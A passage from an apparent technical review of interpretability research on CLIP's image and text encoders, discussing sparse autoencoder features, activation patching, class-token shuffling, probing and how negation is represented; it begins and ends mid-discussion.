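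For the bird photos in Waterbirds, suppressing background features worked best at block 3, or at block 6 under the looser rule. The researchers suggest that diffuse properties such as backgrounds are easier to separate in early blocks, and local ones such as hair colour in later blocks. The evidence for this is weak. The CelebA percentages are consistent with a worst group of 180 portraits, so the gain from 77.8% to 81.1% would be only six portraits, too few to show which block is best.

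The results were stronger for misleading written words. Setting 495 features to zero after the last block raised accuracy on one set of photos with misleading labels from 54% to 79% and lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 0.7 points.

### Features that depend on a region or on the whole image

A feature labelled "dog" may respond to a patch of fur or to the whole animal. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) call this difference "information scope". To measure it, they cut two crops from the same picture, one shifted diagonally by one patch. Most patches appear in both crops with identical pixels, but their positions and surroundings differ slightly. If a feature depends on what is in a patch, its activation should stay on the same part of the picture.

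For each feature, they took the five images that activated it most and compared its two activation maps, $M_1$ and $M_2$, over the shared patches:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{5D}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\mathrm{EMD}\big(M_1^{(m)},M_2^{(m)}\big)$$

EMD, the earth mover's distance, is the average distance that activation would have to move to turn one map into the other, and $D$ is the diagonal of the shared grid. In CLIP's ViT-B/16, the researchers counted a feature as global if its score was above 0.14, an average movement of about 2.6 patches. By this rule, 29% of last-layer features were global.

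Global features were active mainly on a few patch tokens that had unusually large values and were often in the background. Earlier research found that such tokens store information about the whole image and retain less local detail. These tokens resemble the global tokens in the later blocks of Perception Encoder.

Ro and colleagues then subtracted either group of features from the patch tokens and trained linear probes on what was left:

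| Encoder and task | All features | Without global features | Without local features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet accuracy | 74.8% | 75.5% | 64.9% |
| ViT-B/16, segmentation | 25.9 | 26.0 | 11.7 |
| ViT-L/14, ImageNet accuracy | 80.8% | 81.3% | 78.3% |
| ViT-L/14, segmentation | 26.7 | 26.4 | 13.9 |
| ViT-L/14 with larger images, ImageNet accuracy | 80.7% | 82.1% | 82.9% |
| ViT-L/14 with larger images, segmentation | 24.9 | 24.0 | 15.5 |

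Segmentation clearly depends on the local features. For whole-image classification, the two groups seem to overlap a lot. In the model that takes larger images, removing either group improved accuracy, so the remaining information must have become easier for a linear probe to use. The probes could also use whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, because it stayed in the tokens.

The score measures sensitivity to a small shift, which isn't quite the same as the size of the region a feature depends on. For example, a feature that responded equally on every patch of any outdoor scene would have two identical maps and a score of 0, so it would count as local even though it described the whole image.

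### What a feature encodes and what it does

The images that activate a feature suggest what it encodes, but its effect on CLIP's answer is a separate matter. *From What to How* measures the effect by estimating how much the similarity $y$ between an image and a text would fall if the feature's activation $a_j$ were zero:

$$R_j=y-y\big|_{a_j=0}\approx a_j\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

A feature can match the text closely and still have no effect on the image's similarity to it. Suppose the text embedding is (1, 0), a feature adds (2, 1) to the image embedding, and all other features together also add (2, 1). Ignoring normalisation, the feature's cosine similarity to the text is 0.89. But the image embedding is (4, 2) with the feature and (2, 1) without it, and both have a similarity of 0.89 to the text. The feature only makes the vector longer, which doesn't change its cosine similarity.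 An output-head reading of the feature alone would suggest that it was important.

The researchers applied the method to features of the class token after the last block. They looked for features that contributed unusually strongly to a class on images outside that class, and found over 220 cases. Many came from words with two meanings. For example, "crane" can be a bird or a machine, so evidence for one can raise the score of the other.

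Their medical example shows most clearly the difference between what a feature encodes and how it affects a model's output. They trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of a CLIP model for skin lesions. One feature responded to a red hue, and its activation made the classifier less likely to predict melanoma, a type of skin cancer. When they made images redder, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, and accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%.

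They then trained a second classifier on embeddings with random changes along that feature's direction. The drop in accuracy on melanomas shrank from about 21 points to 5, and the feature, which had counted against melanoma, now counted as weak evidence for it. Only the classifier had changed, so the feature still encoded the same thing.

### Can the labels be trusted?

Researchers usually name a feature after the images that activate it most, but those images may not be typical of what activates it. Goh and colleagues noticed that some neurons behave differently at medium and strong activations. In *From What to How*, most of the 17,455 features analysed in a ViT-L/14 had top images that didn't look much alike. Features with stronger activations tended to be clearer, with a correlation of 0.75, so striking examples make features seem clearer than they usually are.

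One reply is to score a feature using all the images. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) compared every pair of images in a large set and gave more weight to pairs in which both images activated the feature strongly. The score is high if those images resemble one another. They tested class tokens from four layers of a ViT-L/14 and its final embedding, and depth made little difference. The best original neuron scored 0.01 in every case, while the best feature of a simple autoencoder with no more features than neurons scored between 0.57 and 0.73.

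This gap is partly due to the scoring method, which rescales each unit's activations to run from 0 to 1. For a neuron that ranges from −3 to 3, images with an activation of 0 get a weight of 0.5, and these ordinary images dominate the neuron's score. A sparse feature has an activation of 0 on most images, so those images get no weight. The neurons could still be fairly consistent in what activates them most strongly.

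Using a CLIP model to supply the labels also risks circularity. *From What to How* uses a smaller CLIP model to compare the top images with a list of names, and acknowledges that this model may have biases. If both models confuse the written word "banana" with the fruit, a feature that detects the word could get the label "banana" without anyone noticing the mistake.

Pach and colleagues avoided this by scoring image similarity with DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. They also asked 71 people which of two sets of images looked more focused on one thing. The majority answer agreed with the score in 79% of 1,000 comparisons, and in 93.5% of those where the scores differed most. This is good evidence that many features each respond to images that resemble one another. But neither method names what a feature responds to, so the labels need a further test, such as showing the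 model the word without the fruit.

### Do other training runs find the same features?

The features also depend on how the autoencoder is trained. Pach and colleagues found that allowing fewer active features made each one more consistent but lowered the variance explained, from 75% with 50 active features to 31% with one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained and random autoencoders on CLIP's ViT-B/32 and reports that some trained features at layers 3 and 9 had a clearer meaning, but many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. The difference from random features wasn't always sharp.

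Sparse autoencoders trained with identical settings but different random starting points learn different features. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether similar features from different autoencoders have the same effect on the encoder's output. He trained five autoencoders per setting and paired each feature with the feature in another autoencoder that was closest in direction, using each partner only once. He then removed the two features separately and compared how the output changed. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

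| Encoder and layer (of 12) | Features per autoencoder | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |

No pair passed when the second autoencoder had random directions, so the matches aren't just chance from having thousands of features to choose from. In SigLIP, the contrastive encoder in the test, a third of the sampled features passed with all four other autoencoders. These features are the safest to treat as properties of the encoder rather than of one autoencoder's training run.

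The low figure for layer 6 of DINOv2 is a reason for caution in research on intermediate layers, although the autoencoders at that layer also had far more active features per token. Li trained the autoencoders on only 4,000 images, and more data might make the features more stable.

A feature in one autoencoder might also correspond to several in another. Li tested this by replacing the single partner with a combination of up to eight features. In SigLIP, this raised the number of passing pairs only from 1,057 to 1,058 out of 2,560, so this kind of splitting explains few of the failures.

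## Does CLIP use the class information found in its intermediate layers?

Probes, class statistics and sparse features can find information about an image's class in the middle blocks of CLIP, but testing whether the encoder uses it requires an intervention. Intervention experiments suggest that vision transformers hardly need the class information in the class token until the last few blocks, because they can still get it from the patch tokens. But most of this evidence comes from other models, and the main experiment on CLIP's class token didn't use CLIP's own output.

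### A perfect probe on an idle neuron

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example of unused information that is small enough to check by hand. A network adds three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*, using three hidden neurons:

| Hidden neuron | Value | Value for the inputs 2, 3 and 4 | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *i* + *j* | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | *i* + *j* + *k* | 9 | 1 |
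| 3 | *k* | 4 | 0 |

Neuron 1 has no weight in the output, so changing its value from 5 to 50 would leave the output at 9. A probe can still recover *i* + *j* from neuron 1 without error, but this doesn't show that the network adds the first two numbers and then the third.

Class statistics have the same problem. A low class-rate for "dog" at block 6 shows that the activations are typical of dog photos, but not that block 7 responds to the neurons that make them typical. Belinkov describes studies in which removing a property from a language model's representations didn't always reduce the model's performance much, even when a probe had found the property easily.

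Unlike neuron 1, a whole layer of CLIP can't be idle. Blocks 7 to 12 of ViT-B/32 receive only the 50 tokens that come out of block 6, so all the information about the image in the final embedding must pass through those tokens. Replacing all 50 with another image's tokens would produce exactly that image's embedding. We need to find out which tokens carry the class information that reaches the output, and whether the probe reads the same signal.

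### Shuffling and patching

One way to test the class token is to shuffle it between images. At block 6, the procedure is:

1. Run a batch of images of different classes through the first six blocks.
2. Reassign the class tokens at random within the batch, but leave every image's patch tokens in place.
3. Run the remaining blocks.
4. Compare the accuracy with that of the unchanged model.

Shuffling the class tokens between images at one block may give a dog photo the class token of a bicycle photo. If accuracy falls, the later blocks depended on the information in the class token about its own image. Shuffling disrupts the model less than setting the token to zero, because every image still has a real class token from the same block, with values in the usual range.

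Activation patching is more targeted. It copies chosen activations from the run of one image, the source, into the run of another, the target. For example, the source could be a photo of a dog on a beach, and the target the same photo with the dog edited out:

1. Run the source and save its activations.
2. Run the target up to block 6 and replace one or more of its tokens with those saved from the source.
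3. Run the remaining blocks.
4. Check how far the output has moved towards the source's output.

If $s$ is the similarity to "a photo of a dog", the share of the difference that the patch restores is

$$\Gamma=\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{edited}}}{s_{\text{original}}-s_{\text{edited}}}$$

With similarities of 0.30 for the original photo, 0.20 for the edited one and 0.28 after patching, $\Gamma$ is 0.8.

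Patching in the other direction, from the edited photo into the original, can give different results. Suppose two patch tokens both hold the dog signal and the later blocks need only one of them. Restoring either token is then enough to recover the dog prediction, even though removing just one has no effect.

### Shuffled class tokens in five models

lrast, in *Early information in ViT CLS tokens is not used*, a lab note of January 2026, applied the shuffling test to five vision transformers. ("CLS token" is another name for the class token.) They were a ViT trained on class labels, DeiT, BEiT, DINOv2 and CLIP's ViT-B/32. At each layer, lrast trained a linear probe on the class token to predict ImageNet classes. In a separate test, lrast shuffled the class tokens in batches of 128 and measured the accuracy of the model's output.

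Probe accuracy rose gradually with depth in all five models, but shuffling had little effect on the output except in the last layers. The class token in the early and middle layers therefore held class information that the output barely depended on.

Some of these models also use other tokens for their output, which could hide the effect of shuffling. DeiT averages the results from the class token and a second special token, and DINOv2 joins the class token to an average of the patch tokens. When lrast switched off these other tokens' contributions to the output, shuffling in the last layer reduced accuracy to chance, so the shuffling worked as intended.

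This control wasn't possible for CLIP, because the version tested doesn't use the class token for its output. It averages the patch tokens after the last block and passes the result to a newly trained linear classifier. Shuffling the class tokens could affect this output only if the patch tokens had taken information from them, and it made little difference at any layer. CLIP's own image embedding comes from the class token, so shuffling after the last block would give almost every image the embedding of another. The lab note can't show at which earlier layer shuffling would start to reduce zero-shot accuracy. The substitute output was also poor, less accurate than a probe on the last layer's class token.

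The CLIP result is more informative about whether patch tokens depend on the class token. *FlowCut* (2025) infers from attention patterns that the class token collects information from the whole image and passes it on to distant patches. But giving a dog photo the class token from a bicycle photo did not lower the accuracy of the averaged patch tokens, which suggests that they don't get much of their class information this way. Vilas and colleagues likewise found that blocking the patches' attention to the class token made no difference in a model trained on class labels. The class token could still pass on other kinds of information.

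A follow-up a month later suggests that the claim in the lab note's title is too strong. Using images from a smaller, 200-class version of ImageNet, lrast (2026) shuffled the class tokens of a ViT trained on class labels, then tested every layer with probes fitted to the unshuffled model. Probe accuracy fell almost to chance at the shuffled layer but recovered quickly in the last layers, even when the shuffling happened just one layer earlier. The middle layers were more sensitive to shuffling in the layers before them, which suggests that some class information builds up in the class token there. The model seems to use this information but can replace it from the patch tokens.

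A second experiment in the follow-up, on the last four layers of DINOv2, tested how well a layer can extract class information from its patch tokens without the image's original class token. lrast replaced that token with random ones, drawn from a distribution trained for this purpose, and decoded the class from the resulting output token. In the earlier of the four layers, this was substantially more accurate than decoding the class from the original class token. In the last two, the original token did as well or better. Keeping the original token alongside the random one didn't help, which is evidence that the patch tokens also held its class information. lrast calls these results preliminary, since the training settings weren't tuned, and the decoder was a small nonlinear network that may account for some of the accuracy.

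### A transformer that counts

The clearest comparison of probing with patching comes from a model that counts objects. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned a ViT-B/32, originally trained on ImageNet labels, on artificial images with one to ten black shapes. Each shape was a square that exactly filled one patch or a rectangle that exactly filled three. The data set had 100 images for each count, and the model reached 100% accuracy on training and test images.

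In the basic experiment, one image contained a square and a rectangle, and a second image contained only the square. Huang and Chang moved tokens between the two runs at every layer and checked whether the answer changed between one and two. They also trained linear probes to read the count from single tokens:

| | Early layers | Middle layers | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on an object token | low accuracy | rising accuracy | above 90% |
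| Moving the square's token changes the answer | no | yes | no |
| Probe on the class token | low accuracy | rises above 90% | high accuracy |
| Moving the class token changes the answer | no | no | yes |

In the middle layers, a probe could read the count from the class token, but replacing the token didn't change the answer. Huang and Chang suggest that attention was still adding new information from the patch tokens to the class token. If so, the later blocks would correct a wrong count by recomputing it from the image's own patches.

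The result for the square is more surprising because the square was in both images, so moving its token shouldn't have added or removed an object. When Huang and Chang moved the token from the two-object run to the one-object run in the middle layers, the answer changed from one to two. Moving it the other way changed the answer from two to one. By that depth, the square's token must have contained information about the rest of the image.

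However, it didn't contain a reliable total. In another test, the source had three objects and the target had only the rectangle. Moving the rectangle's token at block 8 or 9 changed the answer from one to two, but never to three. When the source had four objects, moving the token at blocks 7 to 9 also changed the answer to two, while moving it at later blocks left the answer at one.

This can happen even though a model can't use information that its activations lack, because the two tests differ. The probe had to identify one of ten counts, while the patch in the basic experiment only had to shift the model's output between one and two. Suppose a token only distinguished one object from several. A probe on that token would be right for every image with one object and, by guessing, for one in nine of the others, or 20% overall, although the same token could determine whether the model's output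 was one or two. The probe might also miss a count that the token represented in a nonlinear form.

Huang and Chang patched 20 pairs of images in total, all in one trained model, and found the same general pattern. An ImageNet photo is a much harder case because an object covers many image patches and the background may also help identify it. CLIP also learned from captions rather than from a square-counting task.

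### Can the patch tokens carry the class information?

Even if replacing the class token at block 6 has no effect, the class information at that block may still reach the output through the patch tokens. This route matters more for the class-rate, which is based almost entirely on patch tokens.

A vision transformer can work entirely this way. In the design proposed in *Going deeper with Image Transformers* (2021), the class token joins only in the last layers, where it collects information from the patch tokens without changing them. For models that have a class token from the start, *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) found that in smaller models the final class token had little similarity to its earlier states, and concluded that the final patch features determine it.

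Mean ablations by Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that class information takes the same route in CLIP, since accuracy depended on what late attention layers collect from the patch tokens. Joseph and colleagues also changed CLIP's answers by steering sparse features on the patch tokens, though at strengths that ordinary photos may never produce.

The strongest evidence that CLIP uses information from its intermediate layers comes from interventions on attention, although these concern written words rather than objects. Hufe and colleagues found a few heads in the second half of CLIP through which the class token attends to text in the picture. They varied the share of attention that the class token gives to itself in these heads and divided the rest among the patches in the original proportions. Moving attention toward the patches strengthened the effect of a misleading word, and moving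 it toward the class token weakened the effect. Setting the heads' contributions to the class token to zero raised accuracy on photos with misleading words by up to 22 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary photos by less than one point.

Probes can easily read the word from the class token only after these heads, and interventions give a consistent result, since blocking what the heads write makes CLIP less likely to answer with the word. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found similar heads by a different method and redirected the heads' attention from the patches to the class token. Across five versions of CLIP, this improved accuracy on misleading pictures by up to 46.9% and lowered accuracy on ordinary ones by at most about 1%. The small loss means that CLIP can recognise objects without these heads,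 so an object's class must be able to reach the class token by other routes.

### Patching studies on CLIP

A few studies have patched activations inside CLIP's image encoder, but none tests whether the output depends on the class information that a probe finds at the same place.

In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) added noise to photos, then restored one token at one layer at a time and measured what share of CLIP's image-text similarity this recovered. They also calculated how much each token's patch overlapped with the object named in the text, such as "the lady with the blue shirt". Across 100 samples, the correlation between the share recovered and the overlap was only 0.062, and it was weak at every layer.

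They conclude that influential tokens often lie outside the object, but their measure of overlap makes this hard to judge. It divides the area that the patch and the object's bounding box share by the total area they cover. A patch completely inside a box the size of 20 patches therefore scores only 0.05. In their main example, a token that restored 72% of the similarity had an overlap of 0.049, so it may well have been on the object. Several other influential tokens had no overlap, which would fit the evidence that some background tokens in CLIP store information about the whole image.

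The patching experiment in *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Thube, 2025) is less informative. In a ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, patching the pooled output and the projection had the largest effects, but this is close to replacing the answer itself. The paper also describes the two runs as using the same image with different texts. CLIP's image encoder never receives the text, so its activations would be the same in both runs and patching them would change nothing.

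*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) is the best template for a test with natural images. The researchers used ImageNet photos and copies in which software had removed the object and filled in the background. They tested an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 with its normal zero-shot output. For each connection between two parts of the encoder, they replaced the signal from the original photo with the signal from the edited copy. If the score of the correct class hardly fell relative to the others, they left the replacement in place and went on to the next connection. The small set of connections that kept their original signal largely preserved the classification. This shows how class information can travel between attention heads and feedforward steps, but not whether it is in the class token or the patch tokens at a given block.

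A probe and an intervention match most closely in a version of CLIP retrained for another task. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) gave this model, a ViT-B/16, images of two pairs of coloured shapes. The model had to judge whether each pair was "same" or "different", for example in shape, and then decide whether both pairs had the same relation.

Lepori and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to read this intermediate judgement from the tokens of a pair. They then added the probe's direction for "different" to the tokens of a matching pair and checked whether the model behaved as if the pair didn't match. At layer 5, the probe was highly accurate and the intervention reliably changed the judgement. In deeper layers, the probe stayed accurate but the intervention mostly failed. As a control, they added the direction for the judgement the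 pair already had, which made little difference at any layer.

The shapes and colours themselves lost their influence at a similar depth. In the early layers, Lepori and colleagues could swap one object's colour without affecting its shape, and the model's answer changed accordingly. From layer 5 onwards, swapping either property in the object tokens worked no better than chance. After layer 6, the object tokens attended almost entirely to background tokens, so this information may have moved there. If so, a probe on the object tokens at layer 9 could be reading a copy that the model no longer uses.

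This is good evidence that a CLIP encoder can contain information that is decodable at a point where the encoder no longer uses it. However, this encoder had been retrained to make same-or-different decisions about artificial shapes rather than to match images with text. The original CLIP might process a photo of a dog quite differently.

### A convincing test for CLIP

A convincing test would leave CLIP's weights unchanged and use its own zero-shot output instead of a newly trained classifier. The images could be natural photos with edited copies, like those of Żukowska and colleagues. At every block, researchers would fit separate probes to the class token, the patches on the object and the patches in the background. They would then swap the activations of those same tokens at the same block between each photo and its edited copy, and measure how much the image's similarity to "a photo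 of a dog" changed relative to its similarity to the other class prompts.

It is important to test groups of tokens as well as single ones. The encoder can compensate for missing parts, so testing one token at a time could make each look unimportant. In CLIP's ViT-L/14, two or three patch tokens per image usually attract a large share of the attention from all the others. When Lu, Liao and colleagues masked these tokens in *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025), other tokens attracted the attention instead.

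Patching a whole token also moves everything else it contains, such as colour and position. To test only the signal that the probe reads, one can exchange the part of the token along the probe's direction $d$, scaled to length 1:

$$h'_{\text{target}}=h_{\text{target}}+\big((h_{\text{source}}-h_{\text{target}})\cdot d\big)\,d$$

If the value along $d$ is 2 in the dog photo and 0 in the edited copy, this changes the copy's value to 2 and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged. A failure wouldn't prove that the encoder ignores the class, since the information may also lie along other directions. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) recommends trying several directions at once after such a failure. Changing one direction worked in one of its multimodal models. In another, changing one or several directions didn't have the expected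 selective effect, although the probe was informative in both models.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) reports earlier findings that a model could sometimes still recover a property researchers had tried to erase, and that much of an intervention's effect could come from damage to related properties. Training a new probe after the intervention would show whether class information remained, and probes for colour or position would reveal unintended damage. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes another control, removing the same number of randomly chosen directions. We would have good evidence that CLIP uses the information the first probe found if removing the dog directions from the object patches at block 6 lowered the dog score much more than removing random ones, and if a new probe could no longer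 find the dog in those patches.

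## What do the intermediate layers of the text encoder represent?

Activation patching has given clearer results in CLIP's text encoder than in its image encoder. Researchers used it to trace the effect of the word "no" from its position in the sentence to the final embedding. The effect moves to the end of the sentence at about the fourth of 12 layers. Other tests suggest that the vectors of single words represent meaning best in the middle layers, while the vector of the last token improves until the final layer.

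### One token for the whole sentence

CLIP's smaller text encoder has 12 blocks, represents each token with 512 numbers and accepts up to 77 tokens. A start token comes before the words and an end-of-text token after them. Because tokens can't attend to later ones, the start token receives no information about the words, so its vector at a given layer is the same for every text. The end-of-text token, which becomes the text embedding, is the only one that can gather information from all the others, as *ReFACT* (2023) points out.

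Padding tokens fill the unused positions after a short text. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) explains that the end-of-text token does not attend to them because they come after it. The padding tokens could still gather information from the words, but *Padding Tone* (2025) found little sign of this in image generators that use CLIP's text encoder unchanged. In Stable Diffusion 2, one of these generators, replacing a prompt's padding with padding from an empty prompt hardly changed the images.

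For the text encoder, a class is a set of prompts that name the same thing, such as "a photo of a couch" and "a picture of a sofa". If every prompt in a class contains "dog", a probe can identify the class from that word's token before the first block. A high probe score on the end-of-text token at block 3 might then only mean that attention has copied the word there. It is more useful to test whether a layer represents the meaning shared by different wordings, the relations between words, and the effect of negation.

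### Meaning in different wordings

An early layer-by-layer study came from Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Contrastive Visual Semantic Pretraining Magnifies the Semantics of Natural Language Representations*. They compared CLIP's text encoder with GPT-2, a language model of almost the same design that learned to predict the next word. For each layer, they took the vectors $w_i$ of 10,000 words in sentences and computed the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

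$$s=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(w_i,w_j)$$

In CLIP, the average was below 0.25 in every layer, with a low of 0.06 at layer 4. In GPT-2, it never fell below 0.55 and reached 0.96 in the top layer.

A layer can have a high average similarity and still preserve the differences between words. Suppose the vectors for "dog" and "soup" are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with a similarity of 0. Adding 10 to the third number of both raises the similarity to 0.99, but a linear probe can separate them just as easily. A few large numbers also dominate GPT-2's vectors. In its top layer, the five largest make up over 97% of a vector's length, compared with 39% in CLIP. A low average doesn't prove that the vectors are meaningful, since random vectors also have similarities near 0.

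Wolfe and Caliskan therefore also compared the vectors with human judgements. In four of their tests, they gave the encoder single words and correlated the cosine similarity of two words with people's ratings of how similar or related they are. The fifth test, ValNorm, compares the vectors with ratings of how pleasant words are. The best layer is in brackets:

| Test | Word's own token, best layer | Word's own token, top layer | End-of-text token, best layer | End-of-text token, top layer |
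|---|---|---|---|---|
| RG-65 (noun pairs) | 0.88 (8) | 0.70 | 0.73 (12) | 0.73 |
| WordSim-353 (related words) | 0.72 (6) | 0.51 | 0.49 (5) | 0.45 |
| SimLex-999 (mixed pairs) | 0.48 (9) | 0.39 | 0.34 (11) | 0.34 |
| SimVerb-3500 (verb pairs) | 0.30 (4) | 0.17 | 0.14 (11) | 0.13 |
| ValNorm (pleasantness) | 0.88 (4) | 0.72 | 0.84 (5) | 0.80 |

The word's own token scores highest between layers 4 and 9, then drops by 0.09 to 0.21 by the top layer, while the end-of-text token drops by at most 0.04. One likely reason is that CLIP discards the word tokens after the last block, just as the image encoder discards its patch tokens, so training doesn't reward keeping them meaningful at the top layer.

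For whole sentences, similarities between end-of-text tokens matched human ratings better at higher layers, reaching a correlation of 0.73 at the top layer. GPT-2's correlation never exceeded 0.45. This result is the most relevant to whether the encoder represents the same meaning across different wordings, because two sentences can mean the same thing without sharing many words. Over the same layers, the average similarity between the end-of-text tokens of different sentences fell from 0.98 to 0.25. The high starting value is expected because the token's input vector is the same in every text, apart from its position.

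Wolfe and Caliskan acknowledge that the comparison with GPT-2 can't separate the effect of learning from images from the effect of contrastive training in general. None of the tests concerns classes directly. A more direct test would train a probe at each layer on prompts containing "couch" and test it on prompts containing "sofa".

### Attention to the start token

Two studies seem to disagree about where the end-of-text token's attention goes. *SafeGuider* (2025) found that, in the 12-layer text encoder of CLIP's ViT-L/14, a larger share of this attention went to meaningful words in the last six layers than in the first six. But Lee and Choi (2026), in *CLIP Tricks You*, found that most of it goes to the start token in the last layer. For requests such as "Please segment the player wearing green cleats", the start token got 0.68 of the attention, the words describing the object 0.14 and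 the words of the instruction 0.15.

Both findings can be true, because the share of attention on meaningful words can rise and still be small. Lee and Choi conclude that the bias towards the start token hinders the end-of-text token from capturing meaning, but the attention shares alone don't show this. The start token has the same vector in every text, so attending to it only adds a fixed vector in varying amounts, and an attention head may do this when it has little to add. The end-of-text token also keeps what it gathered in earlier layers, because each block adds to the residual stream. Testing whether the bias does any harm would require redirecting the attention and measuring how well the embeddings match images.

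In two versions of CLIP adapted to long texts, *CLIP Is Shortsighted* found that the end-of-text token's attention in the last layer declined after about the fiftieth token. Details near the end of a long description may therefore influence the embedding less.

### Which word belongs to which?

"A cat chases a dog" and "a dog chases a cat" contain the same words, so telling them apart requires information about how the words relate. Dumpala, Arps and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Syntax*, tested this with a linear probe that reconstructs a sentence's grammatical tree from the vectors of its words. In the first sentence, "dog" attaches to "chases" as its object. The score is the percentage of words that the probe attaches to the right word with the right label:

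| Text encoder | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 33.0 | 26.3 | 17.3 |
| CLIP with a text encoder of the XLM-RoBERTa type | 22.6 | 35.9 | 15.7 |
| RoBERTa, a language model | 34.5 | 64.4 | 53.7 |
| MiniLM, a language model | 34.4 | 68.0 | 60.2 |
| MiniLM retrained to produce sentence embeddings | 34.0 | 57.6 | 22.8 |

Dumpala and colleagues attribute CLIP's low scores to its contrastive training, but its one-way attention may also contribute. The original CLIP is the only encoder in the table whose tokens can't attend to later words, so in "the dog", the vector for "the" can't contain information about which noun follows. At layer 6, the probe on CLIP recognised the grammatical role of words like "the" 95% of the time but attached only 18% of them to the correct word, compared with 84% for RoBERTa. One-way attention can't be the whole explanation, because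 CLIP was also far behind on objects (44% compared with 89%), which usually come after their verb.

The other rows suggest that the drop in the last layers comes from training a model to produce one vector per sentence. The CLIP version with two-way attention does better at layer 6 than the original but still falls to 15.7 at the end. MiniLM shows a similar late drop after retraining for sentence embeddings without images. The probe reads the words' own tokens, so a low score at layer 12 doesn't show that the end-of-text token lacks the information.

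Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, generated images from the intermediate layers of text encoders. They took a given layer's output for all tokens, applied the encoder's final normalisation and passed the result to the image generator, which normally receives the last layer's output. One of their generators, Stable Diffusion 2.1, uses a 24-layer text encoder from OpenCLIP. Images from its early layers often showed the right things in the wrong relation, and the correct relation appeared only in later layers. When a prompt named two objects, the one mentioned first appeared at an earlier layer than the other in more than half of the cases, whatever its grammatical role.

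Relations appear late partly because of how the researchers chose the examples. Their main analysis included only prompts for which every picture from the last layer was correct, so accuracy had to reach 100% at that layer. Many prompts that failed at the last layer had produced a correct picture from an earlier one. The generator was also trained on the encoder's normal output, so it may fail to decode layer 8 and produce a wrong picture even if the relation is already represented there.

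### Following the word "no"

In *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024) used activation patching, which they call causal tracing. Their data came from VALSE, a benchmark that pairs each image with a correct text and a slightly altered, incorrect one. For a photo of giraffes, CLIP has to give "There are giraffes" a higher score than "There are no giraffes". In other examples, the text with "no" is correct.

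The researchers first added "some" to plural sentences without "no", so that both texts had the same number of tokens. They then patched activations from the negated text into the other text, one token at one layer at a time, and measured what share of the difference between the two scores this reproduced. Averages over the examples that CLIP classified correctly by a clear margin showed the following pattern:

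| Layers | Where patching has an effect |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | almost only at "no" |
| 4 to 7 | at the full stop and the end-of-text token, with no single token above about 60% |
| 8 to 12 | mainly at the end-of-text token |

The start and end of this path follow from the design, since the texts differ only at "no" at layer 0 and only the end-of-text token is used after the last layer. The new findings are the timing and the intermediate step through the full stop. The attention patterns support these findings, since the head with the strongest preference for "no" was in layer 4, and the full stop was the token that attended to "no" there. When the negated text was the correct one, the first token of the subject ("giraffes" in the example) also had an effect, most strongly in the middle layers.

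The pattern describes only 153 examples, all of which CLIP got right. CLIP chose the right text in 68.6% of cases, and its attention to "no" was similar when it failed. The tracing therefore shows how negation reaches the embedding but not why CLIP so often gets it wrong. The researchers also patched only one token at a time, which can miss information that several tokens share. Since every text had the same simple form, the role of the full stop may not extend to captions without one.

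### Negation that is present but doesn't help

Linear probes can detect negation in the end-of-text token at about the same depth. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 4,000 photo captions as negated ones. At layer 4 of three CLIP text encoders, a probe distinguished originals from rewrites with at least 99% accuracy, and accuracy was highest in the middle layers. But the task is easy, because a probe can succeed by detecting a word like "no", without any information about what is absent. The probe might also be detecting the language model's writing style, which could be checked with a control in which the model rewrites captions without negating them.

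To test whether the direction matters, Sammani and colleagues moved the end-of-text token $h$ towards the probe's direction $d$ at every layer, where $d$ has length 1:

$$h'=(1-\alpha)\,h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,d$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.13 and searched for photos with 900 short queries, such as one for a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier. The top result was correct in about 54% of searches, up from about 46%, as judged by three models that answer questions about images. So the direction affects the output, although random directions of the same size would be a useful comparison.

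The final embedding still contains the negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) subtracted the embedding of "X" from that of "not X" for many concepts. The difference was 31% as long as an embedding and pointed in a similar direction across concepts, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62. The paper concludes that the encoder represents negation and that CLIP's failure with negation comes from how it matches texts with images.

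A little algebra shows why. If "not" adds the same vector $\delta$ to every text embedding $t_X$, the score of an image embedding $u$, ignoring normalisation, is

$$u\cdot(t_X+\delta)=u\cdot t_X+u\cdot\delta$$

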